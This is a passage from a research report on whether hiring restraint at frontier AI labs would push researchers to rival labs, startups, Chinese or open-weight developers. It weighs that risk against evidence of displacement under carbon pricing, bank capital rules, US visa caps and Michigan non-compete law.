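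These restrictions affected people who already worked at the labs, so anyone who joined a rival could bring knowledge with them. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) studied job histories at more than 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. It found that companies became more productive when they hired AI workers from firms that had invested heavily in AI, and that the effect was two to three times as large as for other information technology. Most of these companies were not AI developers, but the finding supports the view that an experienced researcher who leaves a restrained lab would add more to a rival than an equally able newcomer.

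### Staff responses to the training pauses of 2026

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, researchers who wanted to build more capable models had a new reason to leave. But no published account appears to link a researcher's departure, or a failed attempt to recruit someone, to these pauses.

Two moves happened close to a pause or delay in model work at the lab the person left. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported that Metz had left OpenAI for Meta in August, the month OpenAI paused some of its model work. But he was already moving often. The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back* counts Meta as his third frontier lab in eight months. Cat Wu, who led product management for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and was not a researcher, left on 30 October and joined OpenAI within days. Infobae's *Cat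 Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026) notes that two other prominent members of the Claude Code team had announced their departures on 24 October. Wu gave no reason for leaving, and Anthropic announced its pretraining delay a month after she left.

Many researchers who spoke publicly wanted their employers to be more careful. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that staff had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives must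 prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

If the investor is right, a lab that pauses training may keep more researchers than it loses. But people who want to move faster have less reason to sign petitions or resign in public, so their views may not appear in the news. They could also leave quietly or turn down a job offer, and garden leave or unvested shares could delay their departure by months.

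The pauses are a limited guide to the effects of hiring restraint. They interrupted some training for weeks or months, but researchers kept their salaries and the companies could still hire. A pay cap or a long hiring freeze would affect researchers' careers more directly. The lack of visible departures suggests that a short pause does not cause an immediate exodus, but it does not show that researchers would tolerate lasting restraint.

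### Startups founded by departing researchers

Researchers sometimes leave large labs to found companies, which then hire others. In August 2026, DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, left to start Discovery Loop. Earlier that year, David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on systems that learn by trial and error, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. It raised $1.1 billion in its first large funding round, and investors now value it at $5.1 billion. Hurd told Nolan that an unusual number of researchers were setting up their own companies and "bringing some of their friends with them".

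New employers like these add to the leakage that the formula predicts, and they can grow quickly. According to Nolan's 2025 article, Murati had recruited 20 people from OpenAI before she announced her company in February of that year, and her team had about 60 members by early June. A hiring restraint could add to this growth if researchers who would have taken jobs at a restrained lab founded or joined startups instead.

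Few of the people turned away by a freeze could raise a billion dollars, however, and even startups that raise that much have trouble keeping staff. Fortune (2026) reported that most of these new labs can't afford to offer many employees the large cash packages available at Meta, DeepMind and OpenAI. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in July 2025 but had lost four co-founders within about a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve future AI systems, according to Axios. Another, Andrew Tulloch, went to Meta, and less than a year later Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he was leaving that company too.

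Startups are especially likely to benefit from restraint at large labs. Metz and Sam Schoenholz, an early member of the Thinking Machines team, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. If OpenAI had not been hiring, they might have stayed at Thinking Machines or gone to Meta. Restraint by all the large labs would remove the startups' best-paying competitors and help startups keep more of their researchers.

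A new company can be as careful as the lab its founders left, or more so. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards. But Anthropic now adds to the competition that makes a slowdown difficult, and it recruits many of the researchers other labs want.

### How stable the group of leading employers is

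New and fast-growing employers also affect coverage, the share of frontier AI researchers who work for labs under a restraint. An agreement among a few companies could cover most of the field for years if AI workers keep moving to those companies, but coverage will shrink if the leading employers change often, unless the new ones join.

In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The 10% of companies that recruited the most AI workers hired 55.8% of those who changed employers in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Companies that had already hired many AI workers also tended to attract more. In the United States, companies with twice as much past hiring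 tended to gain slightly more than twice as many new recruits. Li and colleagues caution that this may reflect lasting differences in how attractive companies are to workers, rather than an effect of past hiring.

The group of leading companies nevertheless changed quickly. Li and colleagues defined a core of companies that recruited from many other well-connected companies. In an average year, 72.6% of companies in the American core for AI workers stayed in it, compared with 90.5% in the core for other workers. In Europe, the figures were 66.9% and 91.0%. DeepMind's shrinking share of hiring in Europe suggests that a leading employer can lose ground within a few years. An agreement among today's largest labs might therefore start with high coverage and lose much of it, even if every signatory complied.

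However, the study covers a much broader market than frontier AI research. Its core contains the top tenth of companies, which in the United States meant more than 200 in 2022. The ten most central American companies included Walmart and General Motors. The data end before the current competition for researchers and cover only listed companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

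## Moves to Chinese labs and open-weight developers

When Meta announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 10% of its staff, a Beijing headhunter named Allen Sun quickly booked a trip to Menlo Park, California, where Meta has its headquarters. Sun recruits for some of the biggest Chinese technology companies, looking for people born in China who work at American firms such as Meta, Google, Anthropic and Amazon. Mint reports that some of his clients let him promise salaries that match or exceed what they earn in Silicon Valley.

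A hiring freeze at an American lab would help recruiters like Sun much as layoffs do, but a freeze mostly affects people who have not yet learned the lab's methods. One recruiter's trip does not show how many people accept such offers.

### How many researchers move to China

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) is the most careful count of researchers leaving America. It starts with a random sample of papers from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and follows the 100 authors who had earned their first degree in China and were then studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Because the sample is small, the true share who moved to China could plausibly be anywhere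 from about 5% to 18%.

Moves from the United States to China may have become more common recently. In *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 '귀환 가속'*, 이 cites an April 2026 Financial Times report that three headhunters had helped more than 30 researchers make this move in the previous 12 months, compared with fewer than ten in the year before. The total must be higher, because some researchers use other recruiters or deal directly with their new employer. But the increase could be partly due to these three headhunters winning more clients.

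Thirty people is only about 0.14% of the 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers whom Zeki Data counted at ten companies. Chinese developers also recruit heavily from one another. Nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, the AI research division of TikTok's owner ByteDance, in about a year, and roughly 30 of them joined its rival Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). That is about as many as the three headhunters brought from the United States.

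A third figure appears to point the other way. In September 2026, Carnegie China, a research centre of the Carnegie Endowment, published a study of where NeurIPS authors work. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that China's share rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. The 2025 sample contained 10,280 people, about 40% of all authors at that year's conference, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

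Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* gives a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures almost certainly compare where the sampled researchers worked with where they took their first degrees, so they include moves made over decades. About 3,500 of the researchers worked in the United States and about 1,300 had taken their first degree there, a difference close to 2,145. The same calculation for China gives close to minus 1,729. The figures therefore don't show whether more researchers entered or left either country in 2025.

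### Why most can stay while China's share rises

Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who had moved to the United States by 2019, while Carnegie China counted everyone who published at NeurIPS in 2025, including people who have never lived outside China. So China's share could have risen as it did even if nobody had left the United States.

A larger share of the authors had taken their first degree in China, and a larger share of those graduates worked there. These two changes explain nearly all of the rise. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all authors who did both.

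| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those authors working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Authors with a first degree from China who work there, as a share of all authors | 26% | 39% |
| All authors working in China | 27% | 41% |

If the second row had stayed at 57%, the third row would have reached only 32% in 2025. So about half of the rise came from the growing number of authors who started out in China, and the other half came from those authors becoming more likely to work there.

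The Economist analysed NeurIPS authors and found that the share who stayed in China to study and do research rose from 30% in 2019 to 68% in 2025, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*. Among Chinese AI researchers with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned home rose from 12% to 28% over the same period, according to The Business Times' *归国者*, which cites the same analysis.

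The 28% figure is well above the 10% that Sheehan and Zhuang found, but it also counts people who studied in Europe or Singapore and people who went home as soon as they graduated. Younger researchers may also be more willing to return than people who were already established in America in 2019.

Another weakness of the conference data as a guide to frontier labs is that researchers who stop publishing disappear from the sample. Some American labs now publish less. Google DeepMind, for example, has tightened its rules on generative AI papers. Google ranked first among the institutions in the study in 2022, but Peking University had taken its place by 2025. Some of the fall in the American share could therefore reflect reduced publishing rather than a loss of researchers, although nobody appears to have estimated how much.

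Statistics about returning students are even less useful here. China's education ministry counted 570,600 students who went abroad in 2025 and 535,600 who came back, according to 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026). These figures cover students in every subject, few of whom would have been candidates for a frontier lab.

### What American hiring can influence

An American lab's hiring policy has little immediate effect on students who are still in China. Carnegie China attributes the rising stay rate to two likely causes, more jobs in the Chinese AI industry and tighter American visa rules. Damien Ma, the centre's director, who wrote the study with Binyi Yang, also described the shift as both a push and a pull in an interview quoted in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Chinese restrictions on travel by AI experts may also keep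 some people at home. A careers adviser at Tsinghua University in Beijing told the Financial Times that about 20% of engineering graduates there now apply to American doctoral programmes, down from about half before the pandemic. The decline happened while American labs were hiring rapidly, so hiring restraint cannot have caused it. Lasting restraint might add to the decline by making an American doctorate less valuable.

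Hiring matters more to people finishing a degree in the United States, because many of them need a job to remain in the country. Jeff Li, who earned a master's degree in computer science at New York University, told Mint that he had to work in that field to stay. He joined Microsoft in 2018 and returned to Beijing at the end of 2021, partly because he no longer wanted to worry about his visa. For someone in his position, a withdrawn offer could mean leaving the country rather than joining another American lab.

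Surveys differ on how many Chinese doctoral students want to stay abroad. About four in five of the 6,700 Chinese nationals who earned American research doctorates in the year to June 2024 intended to remain in the country, according to a government census that Mint cites. But in a 2025 LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students overseas, 59% planned to go home after graduating, up from 38% in 2024. The LinkedIn survey is more recent but may have included students in many countries, and neither survey was limited to AI. If the LinkedIn result holds for AI students in America, many of the Chinese graduates turned away by a lab that restrained hiring would already have been planning to leave.

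Experienced researchers at American labs seem harder for Chinese labs to recruit. Rest of World, a technology news site, reported in November that ByteDance's Seed division might offer a candidate one and a half times what OpenAI or Anthropic had offered. Yet three Chinese researchers working in the United States said they would choose an American company even at equal pay, according to 宋, in *陸企加價搶矽谷人才 美AI研究環境仍占優*. They cited better work-life balance and the chance to help build the most advanced models.

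Accounts of pay conflict. Ma said that Chinese salaries had come close to Silicon Valley levels, and headhunters told the Financial Times that some Chinese offers are worth more after tax and living costs. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley packages are often two or three times as large. Both could be true if Chinese companies pay American rates only to the few people they want most. Headhunters also have a commercial reason to describe their clients' offers as generous. The gap is still wide at the very top. ChinaTechNews puts the highest annual packages for elite specialists at 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million, while Meta made offers of $100 million in 2025.

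If pay keeps most experienced people in America, a small fall in American salaries would not send many of them to China. But a hiring freeze would also take away the chance to work on the most advanced models, which the three researchers gave as one reason for staying. If only Anthropic froze hiring, they could look for the same work at OpenAI or Google, but if every leading American lab did, the closest substitute might be a lab in China. An agreement among American labs could therefore lower the total leakage rate, because fewer outside developers would be left to hire people, while raising China's share of what remained.

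If only one lab restrained hiring and gave up 100 researchers, roughly three to ten of them would probably move to China. This estimate assumes that 35 of the 100 are Chinese, since about 35% of researchers at American AI institutions are, according to Economist figures relayed by VnEconomy. Three or four of the 35 would move at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found over six years, and about ten would move at the 28% return rate.

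Most of these people would presumably have gone anyway, and only the additional moves count as displacement. If a freeze doubled the chance of moving from 10% to 20%, it would add three or four people for every 100 the lab gave up. The other 65 would probably add very few, because China has had difficulty attracting researchers from elsewhere, as The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports. Although these numbers are based on how people ordinarily move, they suggest that Meta and OpenAI would each receive several times as many of the people Anthropic did not hire as Chinese labs would, unless most stayed with their current employers.

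Some researchers displaced to Chinese developers would not move to China. ByteDance's Seed had 71 vacancies in San Jose, San Diego and Seattle at the time of Rest of World's report. A researcher unwilling to leave California could work for ByteDance there, and a count based on where people live would still treat that person as retained by the United States.

### Whether a few senior people matter more

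The totals may understate what China gains, because some of the people who move have rare experience. Wu Yonghui worked at Google for 17 years, contributed to its Gemini models and became a vice-president of research at DeepMind. In February 2025 he joined ByteDance, where he leads basic research at Seed and reports to the chief executive.

Yao Shunyu worked at OpenAI on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as operating a computer or compiling a report. He moved to Tencent in December 2025 as chief AI scientist. Since July 2026 he has run a department that develops all of Tencent's main models, covering text, images, video and sound, according to VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI*. Zhou Hao, who had led work on reinforcement learning for Gemini, joined Alibaba in January 2026.

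The ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left for China did unusually well. Two founded companies, two took leadership roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

People in such posts can affect much more than their own output because they decide what large teams work on and bring unwritten knowledge. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that she would worry about tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are most useful. Research on other sciences supports this. Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports that scientists who return to China boost the work of their local collaborators. It also reports that among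 Chinese scientists in the United States, top performers became about three percentage points more likely to return than lower performers between 2003 and 2022.

There is less direct evidence from AI companies. Tencent says activity around its Hunyuan models increased markedly after Yao arrived, but the company has an interest in presenting the appointment as a success, and it had also hired many other people. Some recruits soon leave. Pang Tianyu, whom Tencent recruited from a Singapore lab in February 2026 as a principal researcher, reportedly left in less than nine months. People who leave can also spread knowledge further. Tencent's 30 or so recruits from Seed had worked in the division that Wu helps to lead, so some of what he brought from Google may already have reached a second Chinese company.

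Hiring restraint probably would not cause many moves of this kind. Wu and Yao already had good jobs at American labs. In 2023, Pan Zizheng had just finished a doctorate and could have stayed at Nvidia, the American chip company, but he chose DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese startup. When Yang's doctoral supervisor told an Apple executive that Yang was going back to China, the executive replied that Yang could work in Apple's Beijing office instead. More vacancies at American companies would not have kept these people, because they were already giving up or turning down jobs at such companies.

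Several of them gained authority they might not have had in America. Some returnees told Mint that it was harder for Chinese employees to reach leadership roles there, and Lee described a "bamboo ceiling" on their promotion. A cap on capabilities roles could make this worse by leaving fewer teams to lead at a restrained lab. It might most affect researchers one level below Wu and Yao who have enough experience to run a team in China but are still waiting to run one in the United States. This is an inference from the returnees' reported motives, and no known case confirms it.

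### Whom open-weight developers recruit

An open-weight developer publishes its models' parameters, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can run and modify the models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are prominent Chinese examples. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American startups now build on Chinese open models, often because the models perform well for their cost.

Chinese labs and open-weight developers overlap only partly, however. ByteDance has kept most of its leading models closed. Among Western companies, Mistral has published the parameters of many of its models, and Meta, Google and OpenAI have published some and kept others closed. A researcher who leaves a lab that restrains hiring to join Meta may therefore work on either an open-weight or a closed model.

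No published count appears to cover recruitment by open-weight developers as a group. The best evidence concerns DeepSeek. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution and a Stanford institute published an analysis that traced the careers of 271 of the 356 contributors to DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of these 271, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, and 80 had been affiliated with an American institution. Those 80 were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most are now in China.

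An American hiring freeze would have had little effect on the supply of the 145 researchers who had never held a post in the United States. The 80 are a better guide to what DeepSeek might gain from restraint, because some of them could have taken American jobs. DeepSeek's core team may rely on foreign experience more than the full list suggests. Only 10 of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers had spent their entire careers in China, a smaller fraction than in the whole group, though some of the other 21 may have left no record of where they worked.

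The Hoover analysis also found that 70.3% of contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. It includes only people who worked on DeepSeek's papers, and people who settled at an American lab had little chance of doing that, so the figure doesn't measure how often internationally mobile Chinese researchers go home. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and looked at where they went next, so their sample is a much better guide to how often researchers leave.

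Other Chinese open-weight developers recruit directly in the United States. In November 2026, MiniMax had about 16 vacancies in San Francisco, including one for a head of research on its core models. Moonshot was also hiring people in America, but to help businesses use Kimi. A hiring freeze at a San Francisco lab could make MiniMax's research posts easier to fill, but Moonshot's posts would probably appeal to a different kind of candidate. Chinese companies also look for researchers at conferences. ByteDance and Kuaishou, a video company that develops AI models, had recruitment stands at the 2025 NeurIPS meeting in San Diego.

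Western companies that release open-weight models probably receive many more people from the leading Western labs than Chinese labs do. In Zeki's data, Meta was one of the main destinations for people leaving DeepMind, and Mistral gained on DeepMind in European hiring. The data don't distinguish between staff who work on open models and staff who work on closed ones, so they can't show how much of this recruitment contributes to open-weight models. But if a lab in London or San Francisco restrained its hiring and a researcher it turned away joined an open-weight developer, that developer would more likely be Western than Chinese.

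A Chinese company may test its models more thoroughly than an American startup does, and an open-weight developer can examine a model closely before publishing it, so neither is careless by definition. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have copied it, but how much risk this adds depends on what the model can do. The effect of an extra researcher in China depends partly on how many advanced chips the employer can get.

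The reasons researchers give for returning to China don't suggest that they want looser safety rules. One who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and joined Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large models, said on a podcast, "I came back for my wife." Others told Mint they returned because of ageing parents, racial discrimination or fear of gun violence. Someone who returns for such reasons may end up at a careful lab, a careless one or a university, depending on who is hiring nearby.

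## How large displacement has been under other restrictions

The leakage formula gives rates from 9% to 100% for AI researchers, because nobody has measured how readily they leave the field or how readily outside developers hire more of them. Evidence from other restrictions can narrow this range a little. Economists have studied what happened when governments put a price on carbon, made banks hold more capital, refused visas to skilled workers and let employers enforce restrictive contracts. Some of these studies report a leakage rate. Others report how many people left or how many jobs appeared elsewhere, which doesn't show how much of the restriction's effect was lost.

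### Forecasts of carbon leakage

Carbon leakage has the largest literature, but most of the published rates are forecasts from simulations of the economy with and without a climate policy. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 such estimates from 25 studies published between 2004 and 2012. The leakage rate was typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%. The typical range fell to between -5% and 15%, with a mean of 6%, when simulations added a border adjustment, which charges importers for the emissions released in making their goods.

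The 25 studies are not fully independent. Fourteen came from one special issue of a journal, and most of the models used the same trade database. Branger and Quirion also point out that modellers compare their results with published ones and can adjust their settings, so the models may converge on similar answers. The estimates therefore cluster around 14% partly because the studies share assumptions.

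A newer review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), found higher rates. It examined schemes that require companies to hold a permit for each tonne they emit. Across 25 modelling studies, forecast leakage ranged from -8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Most of the models in the older review covered whole economies, whereas over a third of the studies in the newer one used narrower models, such as models of a single industry or of energy supply. After allowing for other differences, whole-economy models gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower ones. One explanation is that adjustments elsewhere in the economy absorb some of the leakage, which a narrow model can't show. The formula for AI researchers also describes a single market, so it may overstate leakage for the same reason. But some earlier reviews found that narrow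 models gave lower rates, so the difference is not a reliable basis for correcting the formula.

Both reviews found less leakage when a policy covered more of the world. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the forecast leakage rate fell by almost 5 points for each additional 10 percentage points of global emissions that a scheme covered. The formula for AI researchers gives a slightly steeper decline. With a supply elasticity of 0.14, raising coverage from 50% to 80% lowers leakage from 78% to 59%, or about 6 points for every 10 points of added coverage.

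Leakage also depends on which countries join. Chen and colleagues cite a model in which leakage through competition between firms falls from 28% to 3% if China joins Europe's climate policy, because China is a large market and makes many energy-intensive goods. In another model they cite, leakage through fuel prices falls most when fuel-exporting countries take part. By analogy, an agreement among AI labs would leak more than its coverage suggests if it left out the developers with the most money to hire. A lab that employs few researchers now but plans to triple its staff could matter more than a larger one that has stopped growing.

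Measures against leakage reduce it but don't eliminate it. Branger and Quirion compared simulations that differed only in whether they included border adjustments, and found that the adjustments lowered leakage every time. They also ran a statistical analysis that held other conditions constant, and estimated a reduction of 6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues estimated a reduction of about 8 points from border adjustments and 6.5 points from subsidies that reward regulated firms for continuing to produce, but too few simulations included the subsidies to distinguish their effect from zero.

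The reviews differ on whether stricter policies cause more leakage. Branger and Quirion found higher leakage rates when countries had to make larger cuts. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the size of the required cut had no clear effect, and a higher carbon price was associated with very slightly lower leakage. For small hiring cuts, the leakage rate in the formula does not depend on the size of the cut, so doubling the cut doubles the number of displaced researchers. The carbon models give no firm reason to reject this assumption.

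### What happened after carbon pricing began

The forecasts are less persuasive because later events have not confirmed them. In 2013, Branger and Quirion wrote that studies of actual outcomes had found no evidence of carbon leakage. Chen and colleagues reviewed many more such studies and, after discarding those with a medium or high risk of bias, found that results differed among trade, electricity, transfers within companies and investment.

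Their strongest evidence against large leakage comes from international trade, where 13 estimates from three studies together showed no statistically significant effect of emissions trading. However, most of this research covers the early years of the European scheme, when governments gave vulnerable industries many free permits. Firms that get most of their permits free are unlikely to lose customers to foreign competitors because of the scheme. The lack of visible leakage may therefore mean that this protection worked, or that the policy was too weak to move much production. A lab that freezes hiring would receive no comparable compensation.

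Evidence from electricity gives the forecasts more support. Several north-eastern American states limit emissions from power plants under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, and power companies there responded partly by importing electricity from gas-fired plants in neighbouring states. Across four studies of American schemes, Chen and colleagues found a small but statistically significant rise in coal-fired generation outside the regulated states. The estimated rise in other generation was larger but very uncertain. One model they cite forecasts a leakage rate of 45% for California's scheme, well above the 14% average for whole economies. The difference is understandable, because electricity from the next state is a nearly perfect substitute and the power lines already exist.

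Evidence on transfers within companies is mixed. Chinese companies moved emissions from regulated subsidiaries to unregulated ones under the country's pilot schemes, but a study of multinationals in Europe found no significant movement. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies also cut emissions at sites the rules did not cover, apparently because energy-saving practices spread through the company.

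The clearest displacement was in investment. Four studies found that companies subject to emissions trading invested more in places without it, for example by opening subsidiaries there. Among French and German firms, the effect was stronger in industries that need little fixed equipment and can move easily. China's pilot schemes had this effect even though permits cost only about $5 per tonne on average. Many models don't capture this kind of leakage because they are built on the assumption that capital can't move.

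The forecasts therefore predicted changes in trade that later studies struggled to find, and often left out the increases or decreases in investment that did occur. Neither result gives an observed leakage rate for a whole economy, because leakage can occur without a measurable rise in imports, and a count of new subsidiaries doesn't show how much they emit.

The investment results are probably more relevant to AI labs. A researcher can change employers in weeks and has no factory to move, so in this respect AI research resembles the industries that moved most easily. But frontier research also needs large numbers of chips, which are harder to move or replace than an office.

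### How unregulated banks replaced lending

A case from British banking is closer to the situation of rival labs, because it shows how much competitors outside a rule expanded when those bound by it held back. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which usually costs them more than deposits or borrowing. When a regulator raises the required proportion of capital, a bank tends to lend less.

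In the 1990s and 2000s, British regulators set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank and changed it over time. It ranged from 8% to 23% of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. The requirements applied to British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' branches in Britain, which answered to regulators in their home countries. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) studied 277 banks operating in Britain, 173 of them foreign branches exempt from the requirements.

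For each branch, Aiyar and colleagues identified the regulated banks that lent to the same industries. When requirements rose at those banks and they lent less, the branch lent more. The branch's lending growth rose by about three percentage points for each point that lending growth fell at the regulated banks. Branches lent less in total than the regulated banks did, and Aiyar and colleagues estimated that the branches' extra lending offset about one-third of the effect of the tighter requirements.

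The main threat to this result is that something else, such as worsening loans, could have changed both the requirements and lending. Aiyar and colleagues argue this is unlikely, because the regulator based its decisions mainly on how banks were organised and reported their activities. They also found that changes in a bank's loan losses did not predict changes in its requirement.

The one-third figure probably understates total leakage from the rule, because it includes lending by foreign branches in Britain but not lending from abroad or companies' sales of bonds and shares. Aiyar and colleagues expected local lenders to be the most important substitutes, since judging a borrower often depends on local knowledge. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek concluded in a companion paper, *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied* (2014), that preventing this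 kind of leakage would require international cooperation.

In the analogy to AI, borrowers are like researchers and banks are like labs. A company that can't borrow from a regulated bank may borrow from a foreign branch or go without a loan. Similarly, a researcher whom a restrained lab doesn't hire may join an outside developer or leave frontier research. Aiyar and colleagues' regressions track responses over about a year, which is also the length of the hiring freeze in earlier examples, so the timing is easier to compare than in studies of carbon policy.

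The comparison probably understates leakage among researchers. A company that can't get a loan can cancel its project, but a researcher who doesn't get an offer from one lab still needs a job, and the best-paid jobs for their skills are at other labs. Outside developers are also competing intensely for staff, whereas a foreign branch has to find money for each extra loan and may not want borrowers that other banks turned down. But a developer needs enough chips for a new researcher to use, and a bank has no equivalent problem.

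### Jobs that moved abroad when visas ran out

Limits on skilled immigration restrict hiring itself. American companies use the H-1B visa to employ foreign graduates, often of American universities, in specialised jobs. The government caps the number of new visas private companies can receive each year. The cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, and applications have exceeded it every year since.

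Glennon combined visa records with confidential government data on 2,263 American multinationals and used two methods to isolate the effect of the lower H-1B cap on their foreign affiliates. One method compared companies that had relied heavily on H-1B visas before 2004 with companies that had not applied for any. Employment at existing foreign affiliates followed similar trends in both groups until the cap fell. The cut then caused it to grow by 27% more at the companies that had relied on the visas, and the gap widened as the cap became more restrictive.

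The other method used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008. In the first days of each year's application period, the government received far more applications than it could accept, so a computer chose among them at random. The average company in the sample won about half of its applications, but some won many more than others by chance. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary comparison between companies, because luck in a lottery is unrelated to a company's plans for expansion. Glennon found that companies created about 0.42 foreign jobs for each position the cap kept them from filling.

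A company that wants to hire ten people in the United States but wins only five visas would create about two jobs abroad, growing by seven employees instead of ten. The company would not create the other three jobs, either because it can't find suitable people elsewhere or because the work is too hard to do from another country. Glennon found no sign that companies hired more Americans instead.

Companies that already operated in at least 15 countries created 0.93 foreign jobs for each unfilled position. They had already paid to set up foreign offices and knew how to manage research in several places. Much of the expansion was in India and China, where most H-1B applicants come from, and in Canada, which admits skilled workers more readily. Glennon suggests that companies often hired the same immigrants in Canada that they had wanted to bring to the United States.

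The average of 0.42 may be too low because it leaves out the affiliates that companies opened in new countries. It also leaves out foreign multinationals and companies founded after the cap fell, which may have planned to hire abroad from the start. Glennon still considers it unlikely that the true average is close to one.

These jobs moved within the same company. The data show where each company expanded but do not track the people whose applications failed, some of whom may have joined a competitor in another country or returned to university. The 0.42 therefore does not measure the rate of movement to outside developers, and total displacement could be larger if competitors' gains were included.

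The closest AI equivalent would be a national rule that limited research staff at a lab's American offices but not at its foreign ones. Google and Meta, which have offices in many countries, might then behave like the most international companies in the study and replace almost every lost American job with one abroad. A younger lab with few foreign offices would find this harder. The work moved abroad would still be under the same management and probably the same safety policies, so this shift would be less dangerous than an equal number of researchers moving to a careless rival. A company-wide hiring limit would prevent labs from replacing the jobs abroad.

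The multinationals wanted more staff and were looking for a way around the cap, whereas a lab that restrained hiring voluntarily would have no reason to evade its own rule. Labs that disagreed with a government mandate would have the same incentive as the multinationals.

### Inventors who left Michigan

Some restrictions lead researchers themselves to move. Michigan is an unusually clear example because its legislature changed the law by accident. Since 1905 the state had banned non-compete agreements, contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor for a period after they leave. In 1985 a new antitrust act repealed the ban along with several other laws. Many companies had probably asked staff to sign non-competes despite the ban, and the repeal made such contracts enforceable.

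Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, used patents from 1975 to 1996 to follow inventors' careers. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent listed a different employer and a different state. They compared Michigan inventors with similar inventors in ten states that did not enforce non-competes at any time during the period, including California and Washington.

Before the law changed, 24 of every 10,000 Michigan patents showed that the inventor had moved to a state that did not enforce non-competes, compared with 32 afterwards. In the comparison states, the rate of moves to other states without enforcement fell from 20 to 13 per 10,000. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same amount, it would have been 17, so the change in the law was associated with about 15 extra moves per 10,000 patents. Michigan inventors also became less likely to move to states that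 did enforce non-competes, which suggests that some would have left anyway and changed their destination.

Several checks support the conclusion that the contracts caused these moves. The pattern remained when Marx and colleagues left out moves to California, and when they left out Michigan's declining industries. They found no similar pattern in Ohio, which had comparable economic problems. Transfers between states within the same company also did not increase, which is what one would expect if people were moving to avoid limits on joining a competitor.

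The effect seemed stronger among inventors whose earlier patents were often cited by other inventors, but the evidence for this is less straightforward. In Michigan, the rate of moves rose from 27 to 31 per 10,000 patents for highly cited inventors, and from 20 to 33 for the rest. Highly cited inventors appear more affected only because their rate fell sharply in the comparison states. Marx and colleagues traced much of that fall to California and Connecticut. When they excluded both states, as destinations and from the comparison group, Michigan's rate rose from 8 to 15 for highly cited inventors and stayed at 10 for the others. This result supports their interpretation, but it is based on very few moves.

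A non-compete can also change where someone works without changing who hires them. Marx and colleagues describe an engineer in New York who accepted an offer from a competitor with an office nearby. When his old employer threatened legal action, the new one moved the job to its California office. He said the non-compete was the only reason he worked there.

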